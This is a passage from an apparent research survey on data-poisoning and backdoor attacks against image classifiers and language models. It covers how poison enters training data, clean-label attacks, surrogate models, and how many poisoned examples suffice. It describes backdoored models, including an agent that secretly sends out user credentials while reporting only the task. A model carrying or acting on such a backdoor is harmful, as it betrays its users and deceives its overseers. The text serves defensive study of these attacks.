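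These numbers all come from a simulation of one published pipeline. A company with its own crawler and filters could have a much higher or lower rate, and a developer who removes comments before training would bring it close to zero. Graf and colleagues recommend either removing comments or filtering them separately from the page's main text. In their training experiments, planted comments shifted small models' preferences between rival companies, though later training weakened the effect.

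### Advertisements and rewritten text

Graf and colleagues found that an attacker cannot get text into Common Crawl by buying advertisements, which might otherwise be a more convenient route because an advertising network can place the same text on thousands of sites. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Common Crawl saves each page before its scripts run, and the networks use those scripts to fill the slots, so the saved page usually contains an empty placeholder.

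Some crawlers do run the scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in a full browser. About three-quarters of the slots then held an advertisement inside a separate frame, whose contents don't appear in the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but advertisers had written none of it; it was the network's automatic topic suggestions and stray code.

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training, which removes some kinds of poison much more often than others. Graf and colleagues did this to pages containing four kinds of poison, with more than 250 pages for each. Claims that one company was better than another survived on 65.3% of pages. In another test, the poison paired a trigger with answers to harmful requests. The harmful answers survived 70% of the time, but the trigger survived on only 6.7% of pages. Poison meant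 to make a model respond to a trigger with gibberish survived on 1.2% of pages.

A backdoor needs both the trigger and the behaviour in the same example, so rewriting seems to weaken this kind of backdoor much more than it weakens propaganda. The triggers in these tests were artificial strings, which a model asked to write like Wikipedia would naturally drop, so the result may not hold for a trigger such as a person's name.

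### Routes into post-training data

An attacker's odds of getting data into the training set are very different for post-training data than for web pages. A developer who pays contractors for examples intends to use them, so a dishonest contractor may get most of their work included. But one person can write only a limited number of examples, and someone may review them. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists insiders, crowdsourced labelling and interaction with users among the points of attack. The inclusion estimates for web pages don't apply to any of these, so any estimate of the odds is largely guesswork.

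User feedback is easy to give, but it gives a user limited control over the training data. In an ordinary chat, the user writes the request and the model writes the answer, so the user can rate a bad answer highly only if the model produces one. The developer also chooses which conversations to train on, and any one user's share of them is likely to be tiny.

Strangers' text can also enter through recordings of AI agents, which developers use to train agents and which include the web pages and files the agent read. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes the conventional training method, in which the loss covers only what the agent wrote and everything it read serves as context. Someone who writes a web page in the recording can therefore supply a trigger but not the response, unless the page misled the agent during the recorded session.

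A downloaded dataset gives its maker more control than any of these routes, because the maker may have written every request and every answer. The hard part is getting a developer to choose it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), a Microsoft report on attacks against coding agents, warns that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, where an attacker runs code on somebody else's computer. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters. Whoever publishes a poisoned checkpoint has run the training themselves, like the malicious trainer in *BadNets*, whereas a dataset's maker only contributes data.

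*Kerkoporta*, which also appeared in November 2026 and shares three authors with the Microsoft report, is about the malicious trainer. Syros and colleagues planted backdoors in openly available models, so that a trigger anywhere in the material an agent was working with made it carry out an attacker's command. The success rate reached 96.2%, but the attacker controlled the whole fine-tuning process, so this figure is weak evidence of what a contributor could achieve.

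A contributor would probably find the attack harder than the researchers did, for two reasons. First, fine-tuning on the poisoned examples made the models worse at ordinary coding, so the researchers used a round of reinforcement learning to repair the damage. A contributor could not order such a round, although a developer might run one anyway. Second, the poisoned examples included written reasoning that openly mentioned the trigger, and the attack almost stopped working without that reasoning. A reviewer who read the examples would have a good chance of noticing it.

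### Known incidents

Split-view poisoning had been possible for years before Carlini and colleagues described it, so they looked for signs that someone had already tried it. They searched two datasets for domains whose owner and images had both changed since the dataset came out. They found none in LAION-400M and one in the other dataset, where the new owner was only showing advertisements.

Hershkovitz's memorandum, published in April 2026, describes four prominent "real-world" cases of data poisoning, none of which is a backdoor in a production model. One is the work by Carlini and colleagues, who never poisoned a public dataset. Another is a 2018 laboratory study in which researchers corrupted a model for calculating doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. A third is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users fed it racist material, and within 16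 hours it was posting racist messages. That was a real attack through user data, but it used no trigger and its effects were publicly visible.

The fourth case is the Pravda network, a Russian-linked group of more than 180 fake news sites. Investigators found over 1,900 links to these sites across 44 language editions of Wikipedia. Hershkovitz concludes that the network has poisoned AI training data, and points out that popular chatbots gave no warning when asked about its material. The lack of warnings is weak evidence about training, because a chatbot that looked the pages up while answering could behave the same way.

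Even if the material did enter the training data, it would be propaganda seeding rather than a backdoor, because it has no trigger. The network's operators want chatbots to repeat pro-Kremlin claims to anyone who asks about the war in Ukraine. But the case shows that an organised group will put a lot of text where crawlers are likely to find it. An attacker planting a backdoor through the web would have to start in much the same way.

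In 2023, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov knew of no backdoor attack on a production model. As of late 2026, there still appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a data contributor planting a backdoor. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a few researchers' accounts and a search of two image datasets for one type of attack. A successful attacker would also have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might never notice the backdoor.

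## How an attacker can poison a model it has never seen

A contributor whose examples reach the training set still does not know what kind of model the developer will train, how the developer will process the pictures first, or what others have submitted. Not knowing these things hinders an attacker surprisingly little if they can choose the labels, but it is a bigger obstacle if every label has to be correct.

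### The trigger as a predictive feature

A classifier learns whatever features of its input help to predict the label, such as a pair of glasses. In a simple mathematical model of this idea, the trigger adds a feature that is closely tied to the target class and almost unrelated to the features that normally predict the label.

The argument does not depend on the network's design, as long as the network can detect the trigger. Chen and colleagues planted their sunglasses backdoor in two different networks, although one needed more poisoned images. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) reproduced the BadNets attack on a standard image network with about 75 mislabelled images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10.

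Even an easy-to-learn feature has to appear often enough. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) reports a success rate of 88% for a BadNets trigger on 25 mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 pictures in 200 classes, the success rate was only 0.4% with 50 mislabelled pictures.

### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, give a theoretical account of why so many kinds of model are vulnerable. For classifiers with two labels, they measure spare capacity by counting how many sets of irrelevant inputs the classifiers available to the learner can label in any way while still labelling the clean data correctly.

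More exactly, $\mathcal{H}$ can memorise $k$ separate, non-empty sets $X_1, \dots, X_k$ if, for every choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$, it contains a classifier $h$ with

$$h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(h(x) = h^*(x)\big) = 1.$$

The largest possible $k$ is the memorisation capacity. The second condition means that a clean input has no chance of falling into any of these sets.

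Suppose, for example, that each input consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, the true label is the sign of $x_1$, and $x_2$ is zero in all the clean data. A linear classifier predicts the sign of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The clean data don't constrain $w_2$, so the classifier has spare capacity that the attacker can use. If the trigger sets $x_2$ to 3, the attacker submits the input $(-1, 3)$ with the wrong label, $+1$. The weights $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ then fit both the clean and the poisoned data. The clean input $(-1, 0)$ scores $-1$ and gets its correct label, while the triggered input scores $+2$ and gets the attacker's label.

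If the clean inputs instead filled a disc around the origin, they would vary in every direction. Any change to $w_2$ would then tilt the boundary between the labels and misclassify some clean inputs, so the memorisation capacity would be zero.

Manoj and Blum prove that a successful attack exists if this quantity is at least one, meaning that the learner can memorise at least one set of triggered inputs. If it is zero, no attack can meet their definition of success, which requires a classifier that fits the clean and poisoned data without error. If it is $k$, the attacker can plant $k$ backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

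The number of poisoned examples that suffices is on the order of

$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is how often the trigger may fail, $\delta$ is the chance that the whole attack fails, and $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$ is a standard measure of how rich a family of classifiers is. The guarantee covers any learner that makes as few errors as possible on its training set, however it finds its classifier. In this theory, then, the attacker does not need to know the training algorithm, and needs only a rough idea of the model's size.

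The general theorem assumes the attacker knows the clean distribution and the true labelling rule, which a contributor would not. Manoj and Blum remove that assumption for linear models when the clean data occupy only $s$ of the $d$ input dimensions and a gap of width $\gamma$ separates the two classes. A random direction is then very likely to work as a trigger once $d$ is at least on the order of $s\log(s/\delta)/\gamma^2$, so the attacker doesn't have to know where the clean data lie.

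These results apply to two-label problems, mislabelled poison examples and learners that minimise training error exactly. Manoj and Blum calculate the capacity only for simple families of classifiers, so the argument extends to large networks only by analogy. The analogy is plausible because large networks can fit even randomly labelled images.

### When every label is correct

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker can add the glasses only to photographs that really show the senior employee. The face is already enough to predict the name, so learning about the glasses would do little to reduce the network's training error.

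If the model gives the label on a photograph a probability $p$, the usual loss is $-\log p$, and the correction to the model's score for that label is proportional to $1 - p$. This value is 0.01 for a correctly labelled photograph that the model already recognises with $p = 0.99$, and 0.99 for a mislabelled one with $p = 0.01$, so the mislabelled photograph produces a correction 99 times as large.

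Using 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures, Zeng and colleagues found that the BadNets trigger succeeded 88% of the time with wrong labels and 2.6% of the time with correct ones. Even when Turner and colleagues put the trigger on 1,250 correctly labelled pictures, a quarter of the target class, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. The same difficulty arises with text. Kirci and Gursoy (2025) explain in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* that the words of a correctly labelled example already fit the label, so a model is less likely to connect the label with the trigger.

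Turner and colleagues altered the pictures slightly, so that a person would still agree with the label but a network would struggle to classify them. The trigger then becomes the easier way to get the label right. With 75 altered pictures, the attack's success rate was above 50% for half of the classes. To check the explanation, they removed the trigger from the poisoned pictures during training and found that the network's loss on them was high, meaning it had learned to classify them mostly by the trigger.

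The 75-picture attack used a plainly visible trigger. The attack needed at least 300 pictures when the trigger was faint and the training procedure was more realistic. Turner and colleagues also assumed an attacker who knows the architecture and training procedure and has access to similar data. They defend this assumption by arguing that most developers use standard methods and that public datasets exist for most kinds of input.

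### Surrogate models

The attacker needs a model to find out which pictures are hard to classify. An attacker who cannot see the victim's model can train or download a substitute, called a surrogate.

Turner and colleagues tested how much a poor match between the surrogate and the victim's model would weaken the attack. Their weaker attacker trained a surrogate on 50,000 pictures from a different collection with the same ten classes. They chose a design for it that was perhaps the least similar to the victim's. The attack was less effective but still worked much better than only adding a trigger to correctly labelled pictures.

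Surrogates can work despite such differences because the attacker mostly wants to learn about the pictures. A bird half hidden by leaves is likely to be hard for any network to recognise, and networks of different designs tend to learn similar features from similar pictures.

Zeng and colleagues use the surrogate to find a trigger rather than to make the pictures harder. They look for a faint pattern that the surrogate strongly associates with the target class. They argue that this pattern depends mainly on what the pictures in the class have in common, and less on a particular network's boundaries between classes.

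The attacker in this study has examples of the target class and knows the general task, such as face recognition, but does not know the other classes, so the attacker trains a surrogate model first on public pictures of unrelated classes and then on the target class. In CIFAR-10, poisoning 25 correctly labelled pictures gave a success rate of 97.4%. In PubFig, a collection of celebrity photographs, poisoning three of the 12,454 training pictures gave 99.9%. In Tiny-ImageNet, poisoning 50 pictures gave 85.8%. In each case, the researchers made the trigger stronger at test time than in the training pictures.

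They also tried every combination of three architectures on CIFAR-10:

| Surrogate | Victim: ResNet-18 | Victim: GoogLeNet | Victim: EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.4% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 99.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 82.1% | 100.0% | 87.8% |

The average success rate is 96.8% when the surrogate and victim have different architectures and 95.1% when they match, so guessing the wrong architecture did not make the attack less successful on average. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the surrogate's accuracy matters more than its resemblance to the victim. However, all three architectures they tested are convolutional networks, which analyse a picture through small local filters, so the results don't show whether this holds for very different designs.

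Other researchers have had less success with the same attack. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) repeated it on CIFAR-10 with 25 pictures and averaged 56%. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) got less than 1% with 20 pictures and a fainter trigger, even though its surrogate had the same architecture as the victim. The original 97% therefore seems to depend heavily on the details of the set-up.

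### A supplier who holds one class

Nguyen and colleagues study an attacker who supplies all the pictures for one class and knows nothing about the other classes, the model or the training procedure. This could happen if a plant-identification project gets its pictures of each species from a different region, or if each employee sends in photographs of themselves for a door system.

Such an attacker can only make the model output the class whose examples they supply. In the office example, an employee could let accomplices in under the employee's own name but could not make them pass for the senior employee. This is a serious limitation if the system logs who opened each door.

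Suppliers can choose which pictures in their own class to poison. Nguyen and colleagues used a public pretrained network to find the pictures least like the rest of the class, since these are probably the hardest to classify. They left the trigger unchanged. The best version of this method raised the attack's success rate on a ResNet18 victim from 31% to 90%, with a BadNets trigger on 250 CIFAR-10 pictures, or 5% of the class. Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed.

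The next table gives their results for 500 pictures selected by a ResNet50 network. ViT is a transformer, a design that relates distant parts of a picture to one another.

| Victim | Pictures chosen at random | Pictures chosen with the public network |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 45.0% | 91.7% |
| VGG19 | 78.4% | 82.6% |
| ViT | 11.3% | 47.2% |

The selection helped against all three victims, but the attack on the transformer still failed more than half the time. The mismatch between the two networks is probably not the whole reason, because the transformer also had the lowest success rate when the pictures were chosen at random.

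The method did much worse on specialised pictures. On a set of 43 kinds of traffic sign, poisoning 300 of the 1,500 pictures in a class gave a success rate of at most 21% with the BadNets trigger and 59% with the best of the three triggers tested. On PubFig, reaching 62% required poisoning half of one celebrity's 322 photographs. One likely reason is that the public networks had learned from everyday objects, so they were less able to identify what is unusual in a road sign or a face.

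Seeing only part of the class was a smaller handicap. With another trigger, an attacker with access to a fifth of the CIFAR-10 class reached 69%, compared with 76% for one with access to all of it.

### Data from many independent sources

A contributor to a pooled dataset might have pictures from several classes but only a few of each, or pictures that look different from everyone else's. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested these situations separately. Existing attacks became less effective when the attacker had fewer pictures, fewer classes or pictures from a different source.

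One proposed explanation for weak backdoors is entanglement, meaning that the network uses the ordinary content of a poisoned picture as well as the trigger. If all the poisoned pictures show cats, for example, the network may partly learn to respond to the combination of trigger and cat, and the backdoor then works less well on a picture of a lorry.

To reduce the problem, Li and colleagues used CLIP, a public model trained on pictures and their captions, to weaken the ordinary features or to design a more distinctive trigger. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the new triggers raised the success rate on one network from 88% to between 98% and 99% when the attacker was limited only in the number of pictures. For an attacker with correctly labelled pictures from a single class, weakening the ordinary features multiplied the success rate by 2.1 to 3.3, depending on the trigger. That attacker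 still did worse than one who also had pictures from a single class but could mislabel them.

*Diversity Matters*, from August 2026, also uses a public pretrained model to choose pictures, but its attacker can see the whole clean dataset.

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes clean-label attacks as typically needing more elaborate optimisation, more knowledge of the model, or surrogate data. An important exception is the 2026 attack by Yang and colleagues, which uses a fixed trigger designed without a surrogate or training pictures. The attacker still needs some pictures from the target class to add the trigger to. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 95.7% of the time with 20 poisoned pictures and 74.4% with one.

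The attack was harder on larger pictures. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Yang and colleagues poisoned 520 pictures to reach a success rate of 84%, and with 460 the rate was only 59%. The 520 pictures were 0.4% of the dataset but 40% of the target class, so an attacker would have to supply a large share of that class.

The victim's architecture also mattered more than it did for Zeng and colleagues. With 20 CIFAR-10 pictures, the attack succeeded 89–99% of the time on four convolutional networks but only 36% and 50% of the time on two transformers. With 100 pictures, the rates on the transformers rose to 54% and 76%. These lower rates may be due to training the transformers from scratch on a fairly small dataset rather than to their design. On the ImageNet pictures, the attack succeeded 79% of the time on a pretrained transformer, close to the 82% and 85% on two convolutional networks.

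### Which gaps in knowledge cost the most

None of these studies varies the architecture, the training recipe and the other contributors' data separately for the same attack, so ranking how much each one matters involves some judgement. Not knowing the architecture appears to hinder the attacker least. It made little difference among convolutional networks, and an attacker who thinks the victim model may be a transformer can partly compensate by adding more poisoned pictures.

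Not seeing other contributors' data barely hinders an attacker who can mislabel pictures from several classes. It is a bigger problem for a clean-label attacker who has pictures from only one class, especially when no public model suits the task, as with the traffic signs. For ordinary photographs, public models make up for much of the missing data, and the attack by Yang and colleagues needs no substitute for it.

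Not knowing how the developer will process the pictures and train on them can weaken an attack more than any other gap in the attacker's knowledge. Turner and colleagues found that randomly cropping and flipping the training pictures, a common practice, made a trigger in one corner almost useless. Yang and colleagues' success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 96% to nearly zero when they blurred the pictures strongly. It recovered to 51–71% when they redesigned the trigger to withstand blurring and poisoned five times as many pictures, and to more than 98% when they also used a stronger trigger at test time. The origin of the pictures can matter too. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports that existing clean-label attacks became much less effective on pictures that a generative model had made to enlarge a training set.

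An attacker can prepare for common steps such as cropping, but an unusual one could ruin the attack. The attacker would discover this only by trying the trigger on the finished model.

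## How many poisoned examples are needed

The attacks described so far used between a few and several hundred poisoned pictures. Researchers often report this number as a percentage of the training set, which makes sense if the number needed grows in proportion to the clean data. If the attacker needs a fixed number regardless of the amount of clean data, the percentage is misleading and a larger training set is no safer.

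In a 2024 study of pretraining, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data. For a modern language model trained on 10 trillion tokens, that share would be 10 billion tokens, or about six million documents of 1,680 tokens each. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimate, an attacker would need more than four billion attempts to place that many documents, compared with about 190,000 to place 250.

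### A toy calculation

The following toy model is only an illustration, but it shows how either answer could be right. A linear model gives an ordinary input a score of $-1$, where a negative score means one label and a positive score the other. The trigger is an extra feature of size $t$ with its own weight $w$, so adding it changes the score to $-1 + wt$. The attacker submits $m$ poisoned examples that contain the trigger and carry the label $+1$. The model's error on each is $1 - (-1 + wt) = 2 - wt$, and training chooses $w$ to minimise

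$$m(2 - wt)^2 + \lambda w^2.$$

The first term is the squared error on the poisoned examples. The second is a penalty on large weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = \frac{2mt}{mt^2 + \lambda}, \qquad \text{so the triggered score is} \qquad -1 + wt = \frac{mt^2 - \lambda}{mt^2 + \lambda}.$$

The trigger flips the decision when $mt^2 > \lambda$, or $m > \lambda/t^2$. If $t = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 25$, the threshold is 100 poisoned examples. With 60, the triggered score is $-0.25$ and the attack fails, while with 150 it is $+0.2$ and the attack works. The calculation does not involve the size of the clean set.

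Now let $\lambda$ grow with the total number of examples $N$, say $\lambda = 0.00025N$. The threshold then becomes a share:

| Training set | Threshold if $\lambda = 25$ | Threshold if $\lambda = 0.00025N$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 (0.1%) | 100 (0.1%) |
| 10,000,000 | 100 (0.001%) | 10,000 (0.1%) |

$\lambda$ can grow with $N$ when training minimises the average error plus a fixed penalty, because this is equivalent to minimising the total error plus $N$ times that penalty. Clean data can have the same effect if the trigger feature also varies in clean inputs, which it did not in the earlier example of spare capacity. If the feature has mean zero and variance $s^2$, the clean inputs add about $Ns^2w^2$ to the total error. This probably applies to a faint pattern across a photograph, since ordinary photographs vary at every pixel. A string of characters that occurs nowhere else in the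 training text is absent from all the clean inputs, so the attacker may need something closer to a fixed number of poisoned examples than a fixed fraction of the dataset.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* solves a richer model, in which the clean data do vary along the trigger. For a linear classifier, success depends on $\pi\alpha^2$, where $\pi$ is the share of examples that are poisoned and $\alpha$ is the strength of the trigger. If the model can also learn a new feature that responds to the trigger, success depends on $\pi\alpha^4$. An attacker who wants to cut the poisoned share a hundredfold then needs a trigger about 3.2 times as strong, instead of ten times. The paper offers this as an explanation for the near-constant counts of poisoned examples seen in language models. It seems at best a partial explanation, because for a trigger of fixed strength the formula still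 requires a fixed share of poisoned examples rather than a fixed number.

### Seventy-two language models

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues ran the largest pretraining test of how many poisoned examples are needed, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, which gave the largest model 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. For each of these eight combinations, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

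Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and then several hundred random tokens, so the model learned to follow the trigger with gibberish. This is among the least harmful kinds of backdoor, since anyone who types the trigger only gets a useless reply. The researchers chose it because they could measure it at any point during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is harder to study at that stage, because a model that has not yet learned to refuse would comply anyway.

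To measure success, they gave each model 300 opening passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity is a measure of how unpredictable a text is. If a model assigns the tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln p_i\right).$$

A perplexity of 20 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Gibberish scores far higher than normal prose. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably worse.

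With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model with the usual amount of data, and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack did not work with 100 documents, so the threshold for this backdoor lies between 100 and 250. The backdoors also emerged after the models had trained on similar numbers of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between. These numbers were especially close in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

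In most of this comparison, model size and the amount of clean text increase together. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model learns more from each example, which might offset the dilution. The runs with half and double the usual data separate the two effects. The amount of clean text made little difference in those runs either, but they cover only a fourfold range of data and the two smallest model sizes.

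### Batches and timing

Souly and colleagues ran a second set of experiments on Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published copies saved at many points in its training. They resumed training from the halfway point, adding poisoned examples to make the model switch from English to German in response to a trigger. Each adjustment of the model's parameters uses a group of examples called a batch. The researchers varied both the share of poisoned examples in a poisoned batch and how often such batches appeared, so that the overall poisoning rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

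When poison filled a large part of each poisoned batch, up to half, the model had to see more poisoned examples before the backdoor worked. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model must be updated on poisoned data a certain number of times, and a dense batch uses many examples in a single update. This would rarely matter to an attacker who posts poison on the web, because those documents end up thinly scattered through the training data.

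They also tested whether a model that has already read a lot of clean text is harder to poison. They took copies of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through training, from halfway and from almost the end, and trained each on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. At the same learning rate, the attack reached a high success rate on all three after four batches, so earlier clean training evidently gave no protection. But each batch held 1,024 examples, so the attack took about 4,000 poisoned examples, and the experiment gives no evidence that 250 would be enough at any stage.

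### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so Souly and colleagues could test a wider range of dilution. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on data that taught it to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. In a similar experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the switch to German as the backdoor behaviour, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% of the largest.

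The researchers also searched for formulas that fit these results. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5, with $m$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$, they obtained

$$\text{success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^m}.$$

According to this formula, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for any given success rate by only about five. That number grows roughly as $\log\log n$, so it depends only very weakly on the size of the dataset. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same range, so this one may not hold far outside it.

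The number of poisoned examples needed depended more on details of the training run than on the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters, and a contributor can't see or set it. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number needed for 80% success on GPT-3.5 from 90 to 20.

The order of the data also mattered. The Llama attack worked best when the poison was spread evenly through fine-tuning. It mostly failed when all the poison came first, because the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. Putting at least 100 poisoned examples at the very end worked if the learning rate stayed constant, but was much less effective if the rate fell steadily to zero. Random placement is a fair assumption for a contributor to a single shuffled dataset, but not for a contributor to pretraining, whose poison all comes before the later stages.

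Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a similar threshold using poisoned examples that contained no harmful answers. Each example paired a harmful request and a trigger word with a one-word agreement. Beyond about 50 of them, the fine-tuned models agreed to nearly every triggered request, with datasets of both 1,000 and 10,000 examples and models of both one billion and eight billion parameters. The Llama models often went on to give the harmful answer, while GPT-3.5 tended to stop after agreeing. Depending on the model, an attacker may therefore plant enough examples to teach the response to the trigger but still not get the harmful answers they want.

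### More complicated behaviours

Gibberish, a change of language and a one-word reply are simple for a model to learn. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor closer to what a criminal might want. Once the date in the agent's instructions reached a chosen year, the agent would send the user's credentials to an outsider while completing the requested task, and its reply would mention only the task. The attacker in their scenario trains and publishes the model, but their experiments on the poisoning budget vary only the data, so the results are also relevant to attackers who only contribute data.

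Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters 161 times, using between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. When they grouped the runs by the percentage of data that was poisoned instead, they found no steady trend.

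The number of poisoned examples again predicts success better than their share of the data, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, a much narrower range than in the earlier fine-tuning experiments. This backdoor needed roughly ten times as many poisoned examples as the German backdoor in GPT-3.5. The more complicated behaviour is a plausible reason, but the model, trigger and required success rate also differed, so the comparison is loose.

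Chance also had a large effect near the threshold. In one case, four runs that differed only in random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their training losses were almost identical. A contributor gets only one attempt, so they would want to plant comfortably more poisoned examples than the threshold.

An unusual trigger does not necessarily increase the number of poisoned examples needed by this much. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, with no special word, and 90 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 91%. For pretraining, Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* has since demonstrated a backdoor of this more complex and practical kind, in which the model writes out an attacker's command.

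### Clean data that helps the attacker

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that the right clean data can make the same poison work better, whereas the discussion so far treats clean data as only able to dilute it. In their simplest experiment, they took a small network that recognised handwritten digits and trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. When the researchers then put the patch on new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set raised this to 60.5%.

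Before that addition, the network could have learned to predict the label 7 from either the patch or the shapes of the digits 0 to 4. The added images ruled out the shapes. The contrast was sharper in a language-model experiment, where 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect by themselves but produced a backdoor that worked 72% of the time when combined with 100,000 clean examples of the same task. With the same amount of clean data, the backdoor still needed at least about 500 poisoned examples.

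Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model. The share of the target behaviour that the trained model shows in response to the trigger is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)},$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, $q$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, and $a$ and $c$ are constants. They illustrate it with $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, $L$ is 0.03. With 100,000 clean examples of the same task ($q = 1$), it is 0.76. As the clean data grow further, the last term vanishes and $L$ approaches $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, which has the same form as the toy calculation above if $c = \lambda/t^2$. The toy model assumed from the start that inputs without the trigger get the right score. Here the clean examples have to teach that first.

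The clean data must therefore resemble the poison. In the language-model experiment, the backdoor's success rate was 0% when unrelated instructions replaced the similar clean examples. The Llama fine-tuning sets of Souly and colleagues always included similar clean examples, because they contained one harmful request with a refusal for every poisoned example. A developer who tests a supplier's dataset in isolation could miss a backdoor that forms once the data are added to the pool.

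Clean data also helped to hide the backdoor in the experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues. Among the successful runs in which poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 models misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 models stayed at or below 2%. A contributor to a large pool benefits from this without having to supply the clean data.

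### When dilution does work

Some evidence suggests, however, that the proportion of poisoned data matters. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that mixing in clean data can weaken its attack if the defender has enough trusted data. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 study of preference training by Rando and Tramèr, in which poisoning less than about 5% of the comparisons failed to produce a backdoor that worked regardless of the request. In Clarke and colleagues' own experiments, extra clean data lowered the success rate once a batch contained less than one poisoned example on average. That threshold cannot be a general rule, since poisoning with 250 documents scattered through 260 billion tokens still worked, even though most batches must have contained no poison.

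An older experiment with images may help to reconcile these results. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) poisoned a model that learns to match pictures with captions. With 300 poisoned pictures, the backdoor was equally strong in datasets of 50,000 and three million. With 75, it weakened only once the dataset reached about a million pictures. A number of poisoned examples well above the minimum needed can therefore appear equally effective across a wide range of dataset sizes, while a number close to the minimum becomes less effective as the dataset grows.

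Dilution is a much better defence against poison meant only to make a model worse than against backdoors. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that corrupted text raised a language model's perplexity on clean text by approximately $C\varepsilon^a$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share and $C$ and $a$ are constants for a given model and point in training. This is what one would expect if clean examples counteract corrupted ones on the same ordinary inputs. A backdoor with a rare trigger has few clean examples to counteract it.

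### Do larger models need less poison?

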